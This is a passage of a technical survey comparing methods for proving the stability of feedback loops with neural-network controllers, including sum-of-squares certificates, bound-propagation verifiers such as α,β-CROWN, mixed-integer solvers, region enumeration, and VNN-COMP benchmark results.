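*Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) also enlarges the class of Lyapunov functions, using the exact description of ReLU given earlier (w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0). Contact forces obey conditions of the same form, since a contact force is zero unless two surfaces touch. One set of conditions can therefore describe both the network and a plant that makes and breaks contact.

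Aydinoglu and colleagues use a Lyapunov function that is quadratic in the state and the neuron outputs together. Because the outputs are piecewise linear in the state, the function can be a different quadratic on each linear region of the network, and the regions don't have to be listed. Their examples use networks with two layers of 10 neurons. For a cart-pole between soft walls, an ordinary quadratic function is enough, and the solver finds a certificate in 1.7 seconds. For five carts that push against each other through springs, no ordinary quadratic function passes their test, but the solver finds a piecewise quadratic one that does in 2.1 seconds. This certificate proves convergence to a small set around the target. They point out that a suitable ordinary quadratic function might still exist, because their test is a relaxation.

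The richer class needs far more computation, because V now has a coefficient for every pair of neurons.

| Neurons | Memory | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 GB | 2.1 s |
| 60 | 8 GB | 195 s |
| 100 | 8 GB | out of memory |
| 100 | 16 GB | 1,365 s |
| 140 | 16 GB | out of memory |

Certification time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of neurons. At that rate, certifying a ReLU network with 64 neurons, as in the pendulum controller, would take about four minutes. A network with 200 neurons would take about six hours, if the computer had enough memory.

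### Recurrent networks and uncertain plants

Local sectors and interval propagation are still used on new kinds of plant. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) applies them to reaction-diffusion equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or chemicals spread through space. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses quadratic constraints to design controllers, which yields linear matrix inequalities but introduces some conservatism.

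La Bella and colleagues use a neural network to model the plant rather than to control it. They fit a recurrent network, which carries state from one step to the next, to data from a simulated chemical process that neutralises acidity, and then design a linear controller for it. The global sector condition fails here too, because the controller includes an integrator, which accumulates past errors and isn't stable by itself. They therefore develop two local conditions.

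One condition compares tanh with a function that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant beyond that. The two never differ by more than 0.238 times the input, so a small extra sector covers the difference. This condition gives the larger certified region, but the solver has numerical trouble when the network has more than three states. The other approach is to narrow the sector and try several widths, much as Yin and colleagues do with δ. It works at every size tested, up to 50 states. La Bella and colleagues also prove that the narrowed sector always certifies some region if the linear approximation at the target is stable. Their optimisation chooses the range in which the sectors hold, whereas Yin and colleagues fix it before solving. La Bella and colleagues don't run the older method, so they don't measure the effect of this difference.

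In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu reuse the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues with a plant in which each entry of A and B may lie anywhere in a known interval. They rearrange the matrix inequality to be linear in A and B, so it holds for every plant in the intervals if it holds at all the corners, where each entry takes one of its two extreme values. Each uncertain entry doubles the number of corners, so they also derive three relaxed tests that avoid listing them.

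For a pendulum whose length is uncertain by ±0.01 m, the corner test certifies an area of 1.561 in 3.0 seconds. The relaxed tests all certify 1.560, and the fastest takes 0.54 seconds. These areas don't fill the gap left by Yin and colleagues, because Zhang and Xu linearise the pendulum. They also give its friction coefficient as 0.05, a tenth of the value in the original paper.

The advantage of the relaxed tests appears on a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers whose constants are uncertain by 5%. The table compares the corner test with the fastest relaxed test.

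| Carts | States | Corner test: time | Corner test: volume | Relaxed test: time | Relaxed test: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.10 s | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 s | 288.9 | 0.14 s | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 673 s | 2,051 | 0.17 s | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | unfinished after 3 hours | – | 0.32 s | 22,473 |

With three carts, the relaxed test is about 4,000 times as fast and certifies a volume only 0.7% smaller. Within each row, both tests use the same plant, controller, neuron constraints and objective, so the two ratios show how the handling of plant uncertainty affects speed and certified volume. They don't measure how conservative the sectors are, because both tests use the same sectors.

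## Sum-of-squares certificates compared on a fixed controller

The certificates of Yin and colleagues allow each neuron a band of possible outputs, and their certified regions are ellipsoids. Sum-of-squares programming can describe some neurons exactly and search for higher-degree Lyapunov functions, whose sublevel sets have other shapes. Both improvements enlarge the semidefinite program, so most published examples use small networks.

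### Neurons as polynomial conditions

A sum-of-squares program can describe a neuron exactly if the set of its input-output pairs is semialgebraic, meaning that a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities defines it. The ReLU conditions given earlier are such a list: w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0 for a neuron with input v and output w. By the equation, w must be either 0 or v, and by the inequalities, it must be the larger of the two. The conditions for all the neurons together describe the whole network, with the neuron outputs as variables alongside the state.

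Korda gives a similar description of clipping to the range from −1 to 1. It needs one extra variable s ≥ 0, the amount by which the input exceeds 1:

−1 ≤ w ≤ 1, w ≥ v − s, (w − 1)s = 0, (w + 1)(w − v + s) = 0.

Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so a proof has to bound or replace it. Like Yin and colleagues, Newton and Papachristodoulou bound it with sectors from interval propagation. They also add the slope constraint for each pair of neurons.

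Detailleur and colleagues replace tanh with w = cv/√(1 + c²v²), which also rises from −1 to 1. With c = 1.171, it stays within 0.045 of tanh for every input, although it is 17% steeper at zero. They first described this function with an equation of degree four, and later added the variable r = √(v² + 1/c²), which gives two quadratic equations, r² = v² + 1/c² and wr = v. They also propose replacing softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, with a function that satisfies w(w − v) = c for a positive constant c.

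For existing tanh networks, Detailleur and colleagues suggest letting the output differ from the replacement function by a small amount. On its own, this also allows a non-zero output at zero input, so it can't prove convergence to the target itself. Adding an ordinary sector constraint would fix this by forcing the output to be zero there. They leave testing this to later work.

### From the decrease condition to a semidefinite program

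A one-state example illustrates the benefit of the exact description. The plant x⁺ = −2x + u is unstable without control, and the controller u = −1.75y, with y = ReLU(−x), acts only when x is negative. Each step changes the sign of the state, doubling its magnitude if it was positive and reducing it to a quarter if it was negative. The state therefore halves every two steps. For example, from 1 it moves to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25.

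A sector constraint can't prove this, because it allows y = 0 at every state, as in the earlier tanh examples. No polynomial V in x alone can prove it either. Near the origin, the lowest-degree term of V dominates and must be an even power, so V increases when the state moves from a small positive x to −2x.

A V that depends on the neuron's output does work. Let z = x + y, which equals x for positive states and 0 otherwise. The ReLU conditions become y ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 and yz = 0. Choose V = 9z² + y², which is 9x² for positive states and x² for negative ones. Writing y⁺, z⁺ and V⁺ for the values one step later,

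V − V⁺ = (y − 2.25z⁺)² + 3.9375(z⁺)² + (y⁺ − 2z)² + 5z² + 36zz⁺ + 0.5yy⁺.

The squares can't be negative, and neither can the two products, since all their factors are nonnegative. V therefore decreases at every state except the origin.

A solver can search for such an identity as follows:

1. Choose which monomials may appear in V and in the other unknown polynomials.
2. Multiply each equation by an unknown polynomial, and each inequality or product of inequalities by an unknown sum of squares.
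3. Subtract these terms and |x|² from V − V⁺, and require the result to be a sum of squares.
4. Write each sum of squares as mᵀQm, where m lists monomials and the matrix Q has no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of the matrices, which makes the search a semidefinite program.

If the Lyapunov function V is quadratic in the state and the multipliers are constants, the sum-of-squares condition is much the same as the matrix inequality of the quadratic-constraint method. Any gain over that method has to come from higher polynomial degrees, products of constraints, or a V that includes neuron outputs.

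In continuous time, the rate of change of V replaces V − V⁺. If V depends only on the state, the program then needs one copy of the network's variables instead of two.

### Polynomial plants and the pendulum

Newton and Papachristodoulou work in continuous time. They choose a box, bound each neuron's input over it, and search for a Lyapunov function V that decreases there. If the solver finds none, they shrink the box. Otherwise they look for the largest sublevel set of V inside it.

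For the Duffing oscillator with a controller of four ReLU neurons, a fourth-order Lyapunov function proves global stability. Linearising the plant and bounding its cubic term with a sector proves stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. The cubic force there is at most 4% of the linear spring force, so the sector is already narrow and probably isn't the only limitation. With the discrete-time conditions, the sum-of-squares program became too large to prove global stability.

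For the three-state polynomial system with 25 tanh neurons, a second-order Lyapunov function V is enough. The paper calls the certified region a good approximation of the true region, which was found by exhaustive search, but gives no percentage.

The pendulum is the only system on which the sum-of-squares method is compared directly with quadratic constraints. The paper uses a fourth-order V in the box with half-widths of 0.3 radians and 1.4 radians per second, and plots the resulting region against two regions from the Zames–Falb method of Pauli and colleagues for the same controller. The sum-of-squares region is visibly larger, but the paper reports no areas. The methods of Yin and colleagues and of Korda were also tried, and neither gave a solution.

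This failure doesn't contradict the success of Yin and colleagues on their own pendulum, because they used a different controller and a different torque limit.

Inside the same box, a fourth-order V can give a region at most 27% larger than the best ellipse, because the largest ellipse that fits in a box covers 79% of it. A bigger gain would need another cause, such as a tighter description of the network or a different plant model. The plant models do differ here, because the Zames–Falb regions are for a linearised pendulum.

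The pendulum is also a weak test of the method's main advantage, which is handling polynomial plants without approximation. The sine is not a polynomial, so Newton and Papachristodoulou bound θ − sin θ with a sector, much as Yin and colleagues do. In this small box, this difference is at most 1.5% of θ.

Their proof may have a gap in how it handles the torque limit. They add −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 as a constraint, which, as written, excludes states where the network demands more torque instead of clipping the demand. The proof is complete only if the demand stays within the limit throughout the certified region, and they don't report whether it does. Korda's description of clipping would cover demands beyond the limit.

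### Making the region part of the search

Detailleur and colleagues set out to remove two drawbacks of finding V first and a sublevel set afterwards. The search for V does not account for how large its sublevel sets will be, and there is no systematic way to choose a better starting set.

They also show that finding a V in the first step does not by itself prove stability. Their example is the unstable system x⁺ = 2x on the set |x| ≤ 0.5. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is nonnegative and decreases at every step from this set. For example, it falls from 2.81 at x = 0.5 to 1.8 at the next state, x = 1. V decreases as the state moves away from the origin because it has a local maximum there and reaches zero at ±2. The second step detects the error, since every nonempty sublevel set of V contains ±2 and so can't fit inside |x| ≤ 0.5.

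Earlier local analyses avoided such false solutions by allowing only a narrow class of functions, such as quadratics in the state. Detailleur and colleagues propose two less restrictive optimisation problems.

One approach builds V from terms that are all smallest at the origin, including squared deviations of the neuron outputs from their values there and products of the neuron inequalities. Every function in this class is a valid Lyapunov candidate, and the class is much larger than the quadratics. The user still has to find a sublevel set afterwards.

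The other approach treats the region as an unknown. If the solver verifies that V decreases throughout the region and that no trajectory leaves it, the whole region is certified. V needs no special form, because its minimum over the region must be at the equilibrium. If the minimum were anywhere else, the next state would still be in the region and would have a lower V.

This second problem is not convex, because unknown polynomials multiply each other, so they solve it by alternating between two easier problems:

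1. Keep the region's shape fixed and enlarge it as far as the solver allows.
2. Keep the multipliers from that solution fixed and change the shape, requiring the new region to contain the old one.

The region therefore never shrinks. The first region is a small ellipse from the linear approximation at the target.

### Results for two small systems and a robot

The first numerical example is a mass on a spring with bounded damping, controlled by two neurons with the softplus replacement. A fourth-order V proves global stability, so the certified region is the whole plane. As with the Duffing oscillator, this case is easy because the spring and damper bring the mass to rest without a controller. Because of solver tolerance, the coefficients that Detailleur and colleagues print include small linear terms. These terms put the minimum of V about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the origin, so the printed function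 is not exactly a Lyapunov function.

The example uses an implicit time step, in which the next state appears on both sides of the equation. The program can handle this because it only needs polynomial relations between the variables and never has to solve for the next state. For the same reason, the method can handle recurrent equilibrium networks, a broad class in which neurons may feed one another in a loop.

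In the second example, the plant is unstable:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u, with u between −1 and 1.

If |x₂| is 2 or more, no controller can bring the state back. The network has ten ReLU neurons trained on 62,500 samples from a robust model predictive controller, plus two that clip its output. Detailleur and colleagues report the certified region as the set where a fourth-order polynomial is at most 2.84, but do not give its area. Their coefficients imply an area of about 3.0 and a largest |x₂| of about 1.1. The initial ellipse had an area of at most 0.31, so the procedure enlarged the region at least ninefold before stopping at the solver's tolerance.

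They also compare the certified region with the set of states from which the predictive controller can find a plan that satisfies its constraints. The certified region is smaller than this set but includes some states outside it. They report no solving times for either example.

*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) applies the older two-step procedure to a real robot, a two-wheeled inverted pendulum 14 cm tall. A ReLU network imitates a predictive controller that is too slow for the robot's computer. The certified region, shown only in plots, is again smaller than the predictive controller's set. Detailleur and colleagues think a larger region would need a differently shaped starting set, because theirs already reaches the edge of the predictive controller's set. This dependence on the starting set's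 shape is one of the drawbacks the alternating procedure removes.

In five runs of a balancing task, the network's average position error was 1.7 cm, compared with 2.8 cm for a linear controller, but the network's tilt error was larger. All runs started inside the certified region. The certificate covers a linear model, which leaves out effects such as play in the robot's gears.

### Degree, network size and computing time

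The table lists the largest networks in Korda's tests and the sizes used in the other simulated examples.

| Study | Plant | States | Neurons | Degree of V | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korda | linear | 10 | 500 in one layer | 2 | 59 s |
| Korda | linear | 10 | 600 in 30 layers | 2 | 16 s |
| Korda | linear | 30 | 200 in one layer | 2 | 59 s |
| Korda | linear | 50 | 10 in one layer | 2 | 46 s |
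| Newton and Papachristodoulou | polynomial | 3 | 25 | 2 | not reported |
| Newton and Papachristodoulou | pendulum | 2 | 25 | 4 | not reported |
| Detailleur and colleagues | linear with clipped input | 2 | 12 | 4 for the region | not reported |

Every example with hundreds of neurons uses a second-order V and a linear plant, and the fourth-order examples have 25 neurons or fewer. Even at second order, the solving times given earlier for ten states grow roughly as the cube of the number of neurons from 200 to 500 neurons. Korda got no result for 20 states with 500 neurons or for 50 states with 100 neurons, because the modelling software alone took more than two hours to prepare each problem.

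Users can limit the growth by leaving out monomials. For the robot, Detailleur and colleagues build the sums of squares in V from products of two states or control inputs, while hidden neurons enter only through single linear terms. With about one such term per neuron, a network of 50 neurons would need a matrix with about 70 rows, compared with 1,596 if all products were included. But the solver can then miss a certificate that needs one of the omitted products, so users can't tell from a failed search whether the controller, the degree or the choice of monomials is the cause.

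### Clamped sensors and angles

Yang and colleagues, who verify their certificates by bound propagation, object that sum-of-squares methods can't handle their lidar model because it divides by a cosine and clamps the result. Semialgebraic descriptions partly resolve this problem, since they represent both operations exactly. Clamping needs only Korda's extra variable, rescaled to the new limits. Division becomes the equation vc = h, where v is the reading, c is the cosine and h is the height.

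The tilt angle is harder to handle. Treating its sine and cosine as separate variables whose squares add up to 1 makes every ray's cosine linear in them. But the controller uses an estimate of the tilt itself, and no polynomial equation links an angle to its sine. A sector can bound the difference, as in the pendulum example. Over the 36° that Yang and colleagues allow, θ − sin θ is at most 6.4% of θ, so the resulting proof would be sound but somewhat conservative.

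The size of the program is probably a bigger obstacle than the sensor model. The lidar problem has eight states, six measured and six predicted readings, a clamping variable for each reading, and 16 neurons in the controller. These 48 variables exclude the observer's network, the sines and cosines, and the next time step. With all monomials included, the matrix already has 1,225 rows for polynomials of degree four and 20,825 for degree six.

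## The same trained network checked by different verifiers

Quadratic-constraint and sum-of-squares methods search for a Lyapunov function. When the Lyapunov function V is itself a trained network, a verifier only has to check whether it satisfies the conditions, so several verifiers can receive the same controller, the same V and the same box. These inputs fix the largest level up to which V decreases, so two complete verifiers that apply the same rule would certify the same region given enough time. These comparisons therefore mostly measure computing time. The certified regions differ only if a verifier runs out of time, excludes a larger hole around the target, or uses a stricter rule to get from a checked box to a certified region.

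### How each verifier checks the decrease condition

The earlier system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x²/2 shows how two of the approaches differ. V changes at the rate x⁴ − x². Suppose the task is to prove that this rate is negative for x between 0.4 and 0.8, where its largest value is −0.134.

An SMT solver such as dReal is given the opposite claim, that x⁴ − x² is zero or positive for some x in this range, and tries to rule it out. Its basic tool is interval arithmetic. On the whole range, x⁴ is at most 0.41 and x² is at least 0.16, so the upper bound on the difference is 0.25. Because this bound is positive, the solver splits the range in half. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the upper bound is −0.03, which rules out a violation there. Between 0.6 and 0.8 it is 0.05, so the solver splits this half again and gets negative upper bounds on both quarters. dReal also prunes parts of boxes that can't contain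 a solution. If a box becomes small enough for the tolerance δ and the solver still can't rule it out, it reports a possible violation.

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats each appearance of a variable as if it could take a different value. In a network, every state feeds many neurons, so the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

Bound propagation keeps the connection between the terms by bounding each with a straight line in x instead of a constant. On the same range, −x² lies below its tangent 0.36 − 1.2x, and x⁴ lies below the chord 0.96x − 0.3584. The sum of these lines, 0.0016 − 0.24x, is at most −0.094, which proves the condition without splitting the range. α,β-CROWN computes such lines for every operation in the controller, the plant and V. It adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound, and splits the box where the bound still fails.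 Yang and colleagues also changed the splitting to favour cuts through the target, where the decrease shrinks to zero.

A mixed-integer solver describes each ReLU neuron exactly. If the neuron's input v lies between l < 0 and h > 0, its output w satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ hz, w ≤ v − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

Setting z = 1 forces w = v, and setting z = 0 forces w = 0. The solver maximizes V(g(x)) − V(x) over states outside the excluded hole, and a negative maximum proves the condition. It first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that bounds the maximum, and then fixes neurons on or off until the bound is tight enough. Forty undecided neurons have about 10¹² combinations, although the solver usually discards most of them early. Smooth nonlinear equations of motion don't fit this format, so a curve like x³ first has to be replaced or enclosed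 by straight segments.

Region enumeration requires V to be a ReLU network. Hyperlyve, the tool of Yarbrough and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Find one linear region of the first layer and record which neurons are on.
2. Cross each face of the region by flipping the neurons that switch there. A small linear program looks for the largest ball that fits on the other side, which shows whether a region exists there.
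3. Repeat this for the next layer inside each region. Regions with different parents never overlap, so the processor cores can work on them separately.
4. Evaluate V at the corners of each final region. V is linear there, so its minimum is at a corner.
5. Bound the rate of change ∇V·g(x) on each final region, splitting where necessary. The gradient ∇V is constant there, so only the closed-loop dynamics need bounding.

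The function V = |x₁| + |x₂| has four regions, one for each quadrant. The earlier system with no polynomial Lyapunov function is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂. Where both states are positive, the gradient of V is (1, 1), so V changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂. This rate is negative when neither state exceeds 1, except at the origin, where it is zero. At (3, 3) the rate is +3, so a check on a box containing this point would return a counterexample. The other three quadrants give similar expressions, each with x₁x₂ as the only nonlinear term.

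### The sublevel-set rule

Until 2024, methods of this kind usually took two steps. They proved that V decreases everywhere in a box and then certified the largest sublevel set inside it. Yang and colleagues replaced this with a single condition. Every state x in the box must satisfy at least one of the following:

- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state g(x) is also in the box.

The certified region is then the part of the set V < ρ inside the box, as under the α,β-CROWN tutorial's criterion described earlier.

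Their example is the two-state system x⁺ = 0.9x with V = |x|² and the box from −1 to 1. Every state moves straight towards the origin, so the new condition certifies the whole box. The older procedure certifies only the inscribed circle, which covers 79% of the box. The gap widens quickly with dimension. In the six-state version, the inscribed ball fills only 8% of the box, so the new condition certifies twelve times the volume.

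The first alternative also makes the check easier, since states with V ≥ ρ pass automatically. The older procedure required V to decrease even at states outside the certified region. Yang and colleagues report that for their six-state quadrotor, a gradient search could always find violations of that stricter condition during training, so no network was worth verifying.

They also point out that the older procedure doesn't guarantee an invariant set. In discrete time, a state can jump from inside the box to a point outside it where V is lower. The new condition excludes this by requiring the next state to be in the box. A quadratic V doesn't have this problem because each of its sublevel sets is a single ellipsoid, but a neural V can have separate low regions.

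Yang and colleagues tested the rule on existing pendulum and path-tracking networks trained with DITL, a method that Wu, Clark and colleagues published in 2023. For both systems, the new rule certifies a visibly larger region than DITL's own procedure does for the same controller and V. The paper plots the regions without giving their areas, so the size of the gain is unknown.

This gain comes from the rule, not from bound propagation. If V is a ReLU network, the mixed-integer program already contains V(x) as a variable, so V(x) ≤ ρ adds only one linear constraint. DITL's solver could therefore probably have certified the larger regions too, although Yang and colleagues write that mixed-integer solvers don't directly handle a region defined through V.

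### Mixed-integer programming against bound propagation

The same study times α,β-CROWN against DITL's mixed-integer verifier on four sets of networks trained with DITL.

| System | States | Mixed-integer verifier | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s | 0.7 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s | 1.1 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s | 3.5 |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s | 8.9 |

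The mixed-integer verifier is faster on the pendulum, where most of α,β-CROWN's 11.3 seconds is start-up time, but it becomes slower relative to α,β-CROWN as the number of states grows. This trend is based on only four systems, and on the PVTOL aircraft both tools checked a region that a coding error had made too small.

The ratios also reflect changes in both the solver and the condition it checks. DITL's verifier checks the decrease over the whole box, while α,β-CROWN checks the new condition, which exempts every state with V ≥ ρ but adds the requirement on the next state. Part of the speedup may therefore come from the easier condition. The study doesn't run both solvers on the same condition, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

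### dReal against bound propagation

Li and colleagues compare α,β-CROWN with dReal in continuous time, where the decrease condition contains the gradient of V. By the chain rule, the gradient of a tanh network contains the derivative of tanh, which is 1 − tanh². Existing tools could bound this by bounding tanh first and then its square, but the errors of the two steps add up. Li and colleagues instead derive linear bounds directly for the derivative, whose graph is bell-shaped. Where the graph curves downwards, a chord bounds it from below and a tangent from above. Where it curves upwards, the tangent is the lower bound and the chord is the upper bound. If the curvature changes within a range, they use a tangent that passes through the curve's endpoint or stays clear of it.

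For inputs between 1 and 2, with tangents taken at the midpoint, the two-step bounds are up to 0.102 apart and the direct bounds up to 0.076. The gain is modest for one neuron, but it applies to every tanh in V and to every piece of the box. Products are still difficult to bound because straight lines fit them poorly, and the rate of change of V is a sum of products, each of one component of the gradient and one component of the dynamics. Li and colleagues give this as the reason their verification is hard to extend to higher dimensions.

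Their second change concerns the levels. They want to prove that V decreases between a low level c₁, which surrounds the excluded hole, and a high level c₂. Nobody knows in advance which levels will pass, so the algorithm of Yang and colleagues starts from an estimate, raises or lowers it until the verification result changes, and then bisects. Each candidate requires a complete verification run. Finding a level between 0 and 1 to three decimal places takes about ten runs.

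Li and colleagues adjust the levels during a single run:

1. Bound V and its rate of change on a batch of pieces, and set aside the pieces that pass.
2. Take the worst remaining piece and search it for a counterexample.
3. If there is one, move the nearer of the two levels just past its value of V, so that the band no longer contains it.
4. Split the remaining pieces and continue.

The band only gets narrower, so pieces that have already passed never need another check. For example, if the band runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and a counterexample has V = 0.985, the upper level drops to just below 0.985 and the run continues. The drawback is that the band can't widen again. The procedure never tries a c₂ above the starting value, and a counterexample near the middle of the band removes about half of it at once.

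The table gives the times of Li and colleagues for one example of each system, with the speedups recomputed from them.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 |
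| Path tracking, large limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, small limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s | – |

The paper gives the range of speedups as 40 to 10,000, but both path-tracking speedups are below 40. The upper end comes from the Van der Pol oscillator, on which dReal took almost 11 hours. The largest speedup on any other system is 434.

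α,β-CROWN takes between 3 and 4 seconds on every two-state system, although dReal's times for the same systems differ by a factor of 345. Start-up probably accounts for much of those seconds. If so, the two-state tests are too easy to measure α,β-CROWN's speed, and the speedups mainly record how much trouble dReal had.

Li and colleagues also do not state the hardware or dReal's tolerance δ, both of which could change the ratios. A smaller δ makes dReal split a box further before it stops. dReal also runs on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs, so some of the speedup comes from the hardware. Even so, a speedup of 30 times or more on all six two-state systems is too large for these details to reverse the order.

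Although dReal returned no answer for the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN needed 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long as for a two-state system. A bisection with ten such runs would have taken about nine days. For the planar quadrotor, the 58 hours mentioned earlier covered only a band from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001.

In discrete time, where the condition contains no gradient, Yang and colleagues verified their own planar quadrotor completely in 1.1 hours. Their box was far smaller and their networks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using discrete time.

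### Region enumeration against bound propagation

In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues gave the same ReLU Lyapunov functions to Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a newer verifier that also runs on graphics processors. All three had to prove the conditions over the same box, excluding only states within 10⁻⁶ of the origin in every coordinate. The time limit was one hour.

| System | States | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
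|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, small box | 2 | no | 9.8 s | 5.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Polynomial system, large box | 2 | no | 10.9 s | 6.4 s | 3.3 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link arm | 4 | yes | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143 s |
| Epidemic | 3 | no | 13.4 s | 7.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Epidemic | 4 | no | 15.5 s | over 1 hour | 3.2 s |
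| Epidemic | 5 | no | 139.7 s | over 1 hour | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic | 6 | no | 21.8 s | over 1 hour | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic | 7 to 10 | no | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 s |

Only two of these systems have a neural controller. On the pendulum, whose controller has 12 neurons, Hyperlyve and Vibecheck are practically tied. The two-link arm, whose controller has 256 neurons, is the only neural feedback loop on which enumeration has a clear advantage. Hyperlyve was at least 25 times as fast there as the other two verifiers, but the exact factor is unknown because neither of them finished.

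Vibecheck is faster on the Lorenz system, whose V has the most linear regions in this test. Hyperlyve has to visit all of them. At the other extreme, the V for the ten-state epidemic model has only about a hundredth as many regions. Hyperlyve takes about 3 seconds whether the model has three states or ten, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead, and the test is weak evidence of how enumeration scales with dimension.

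The number of states doesn't predict α,β-CROWN's running time either. α,β-CROWN took six times as long on the five-state epidemic model as on the six-state one. Each size has its own random contact network and its own trained V, so neighbouring rows differ in more than the number of states.

Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core AMD processor without a graphics card. The other two tools used an AMD MI210, a data-centre graphics processor, and Yarbrough and colleagues report similar times on an NVIDIA A100. Hyperlyve's advantage therefore doesn't come from a more powerful machine, but Hyperlyve needs many cores. On an eight-core laptop, its longer runs would probably take several times as long.

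The set-up also favours enumeration in other ways. Every V in the test is a ReLU network trained for Hyperlyve, and its gradient jumps at each boundary between regions. Bound propagation has to handle these jumps together with the dynamics, whereas enumeration removes them before it computes any bounds. Hyperlyve can't check a V built from tanh and sigmoid functions, such as those of Li and colleagues, so the ranking from this test doesn't apply to them. The test also uses Hyperlyve's usual setting of a tiny excluded hole.

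However, the team did tune its main competitor, α,β-CROWN. It switched on a recent improvement that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the domain, which helped α,β-CROWN substantially. It also reports α,β-CROWN's times with the splitting strategy that was faster in these tests.

A second test uses candidate functions that Hyperlyve rejected during training. On early candidates, which fail in many places, all three tools find a first counterexample in about 2 seconds. The tools differ on late candidates, which are almost correct. In the arm's late candidate, only one region still contained a violation. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck ran out of time.

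Hyperlyve can also continue past the first violation and return a counterexample from every failing region. For an early Lorenz candidate, it returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds. This is useful for counterexample-guided training, but the run time isn't comparable to that of a verifier that stops at the first violation.

Yarbrough and colleagues also compare Hyperlyve on eight networks with RPM and Relucent, two older programs that list linear regions. This comparison does not involve a stability proof. The advertised speedup of more than 150 times comes from one network for aircraft collision avoidance, on which Relucent took 1,212 seconds and Hyperlyve took 8. RPM took 350 seconds, so Hyperlyve was about 44 times as fast as the better competitor. On three of the eight networks, one of the older programs was slightly faster than Hyperlyve. Two networks were too large for either older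 program to finish within an hour.

RPM's more basic problem is that it returns incorrect results for networks with a corner where many region boundaries meet. A piecewise-linear Lyapunov function must have such a corner at the origin, because it is zero there and positive elsewhere. Hyperlyve was about four times as fast as Relucent on the Lyapunov function for the Lorenz system, but slower on the one for the six-state epidemic model, taking 4.6 seconds to Relucent's 3.0.

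### Competitions

In every comparison so far, the testers had developed one of the tools. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) reduces this conflict of interest. Its organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, although the developers choose their tools' settings. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

The competition has included Lyapunov problems since 2024. The first benchmark, LSNC, used smooth nonlinear dynamics with sines and cosines. Its successor, LSNC-ReLU, appeared in 2025 and 2026. It replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network fitted to them, so a tool needs to support only one kind of nonlinearity. A certificate therefore holds for the fitted network, not for the original equations, as with the mixed-integer proofs of Dai and colleagues.

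Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. LSNC-ReLU has 80 specifications for one network with six inputs and 275 parameters. For each specification, the verifier checks whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ with randomly chosen levels. A proof for one ring is only part of a certificate, because in discrete time a state may jump across a ring without landing in it.

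| Tool | Rings proved | Rings refuted | Solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A fifth tool, Agate, returned eight invalid counterexamples, and its developer attributes such errors to a late programming mistake. NeuralSAT, n2v and SuperSimple were entered for every benchmark in this track but solved none of the rings.

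The time limits add up to about 0.6 hours, or less than half a minute per ring. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved everything within these limits, and they tied because speed earned no extra points. No other tool proved a single ring. Network size can't explain this, since PyRAT, one of those tools, proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those properties concern small changes to one image, whereas a ring can extend over a large part of the state space.

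The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU and six of the other 23 main-track benchmarks. The team trained the LSNC-ReLU networks with the method of Shi and colleagues, which optimises the kind of bounds that α,β-CROWN computes. A perfect score for α,β-CROWN is therefore weak evidence of how well it would verify controllers trained in other ways.

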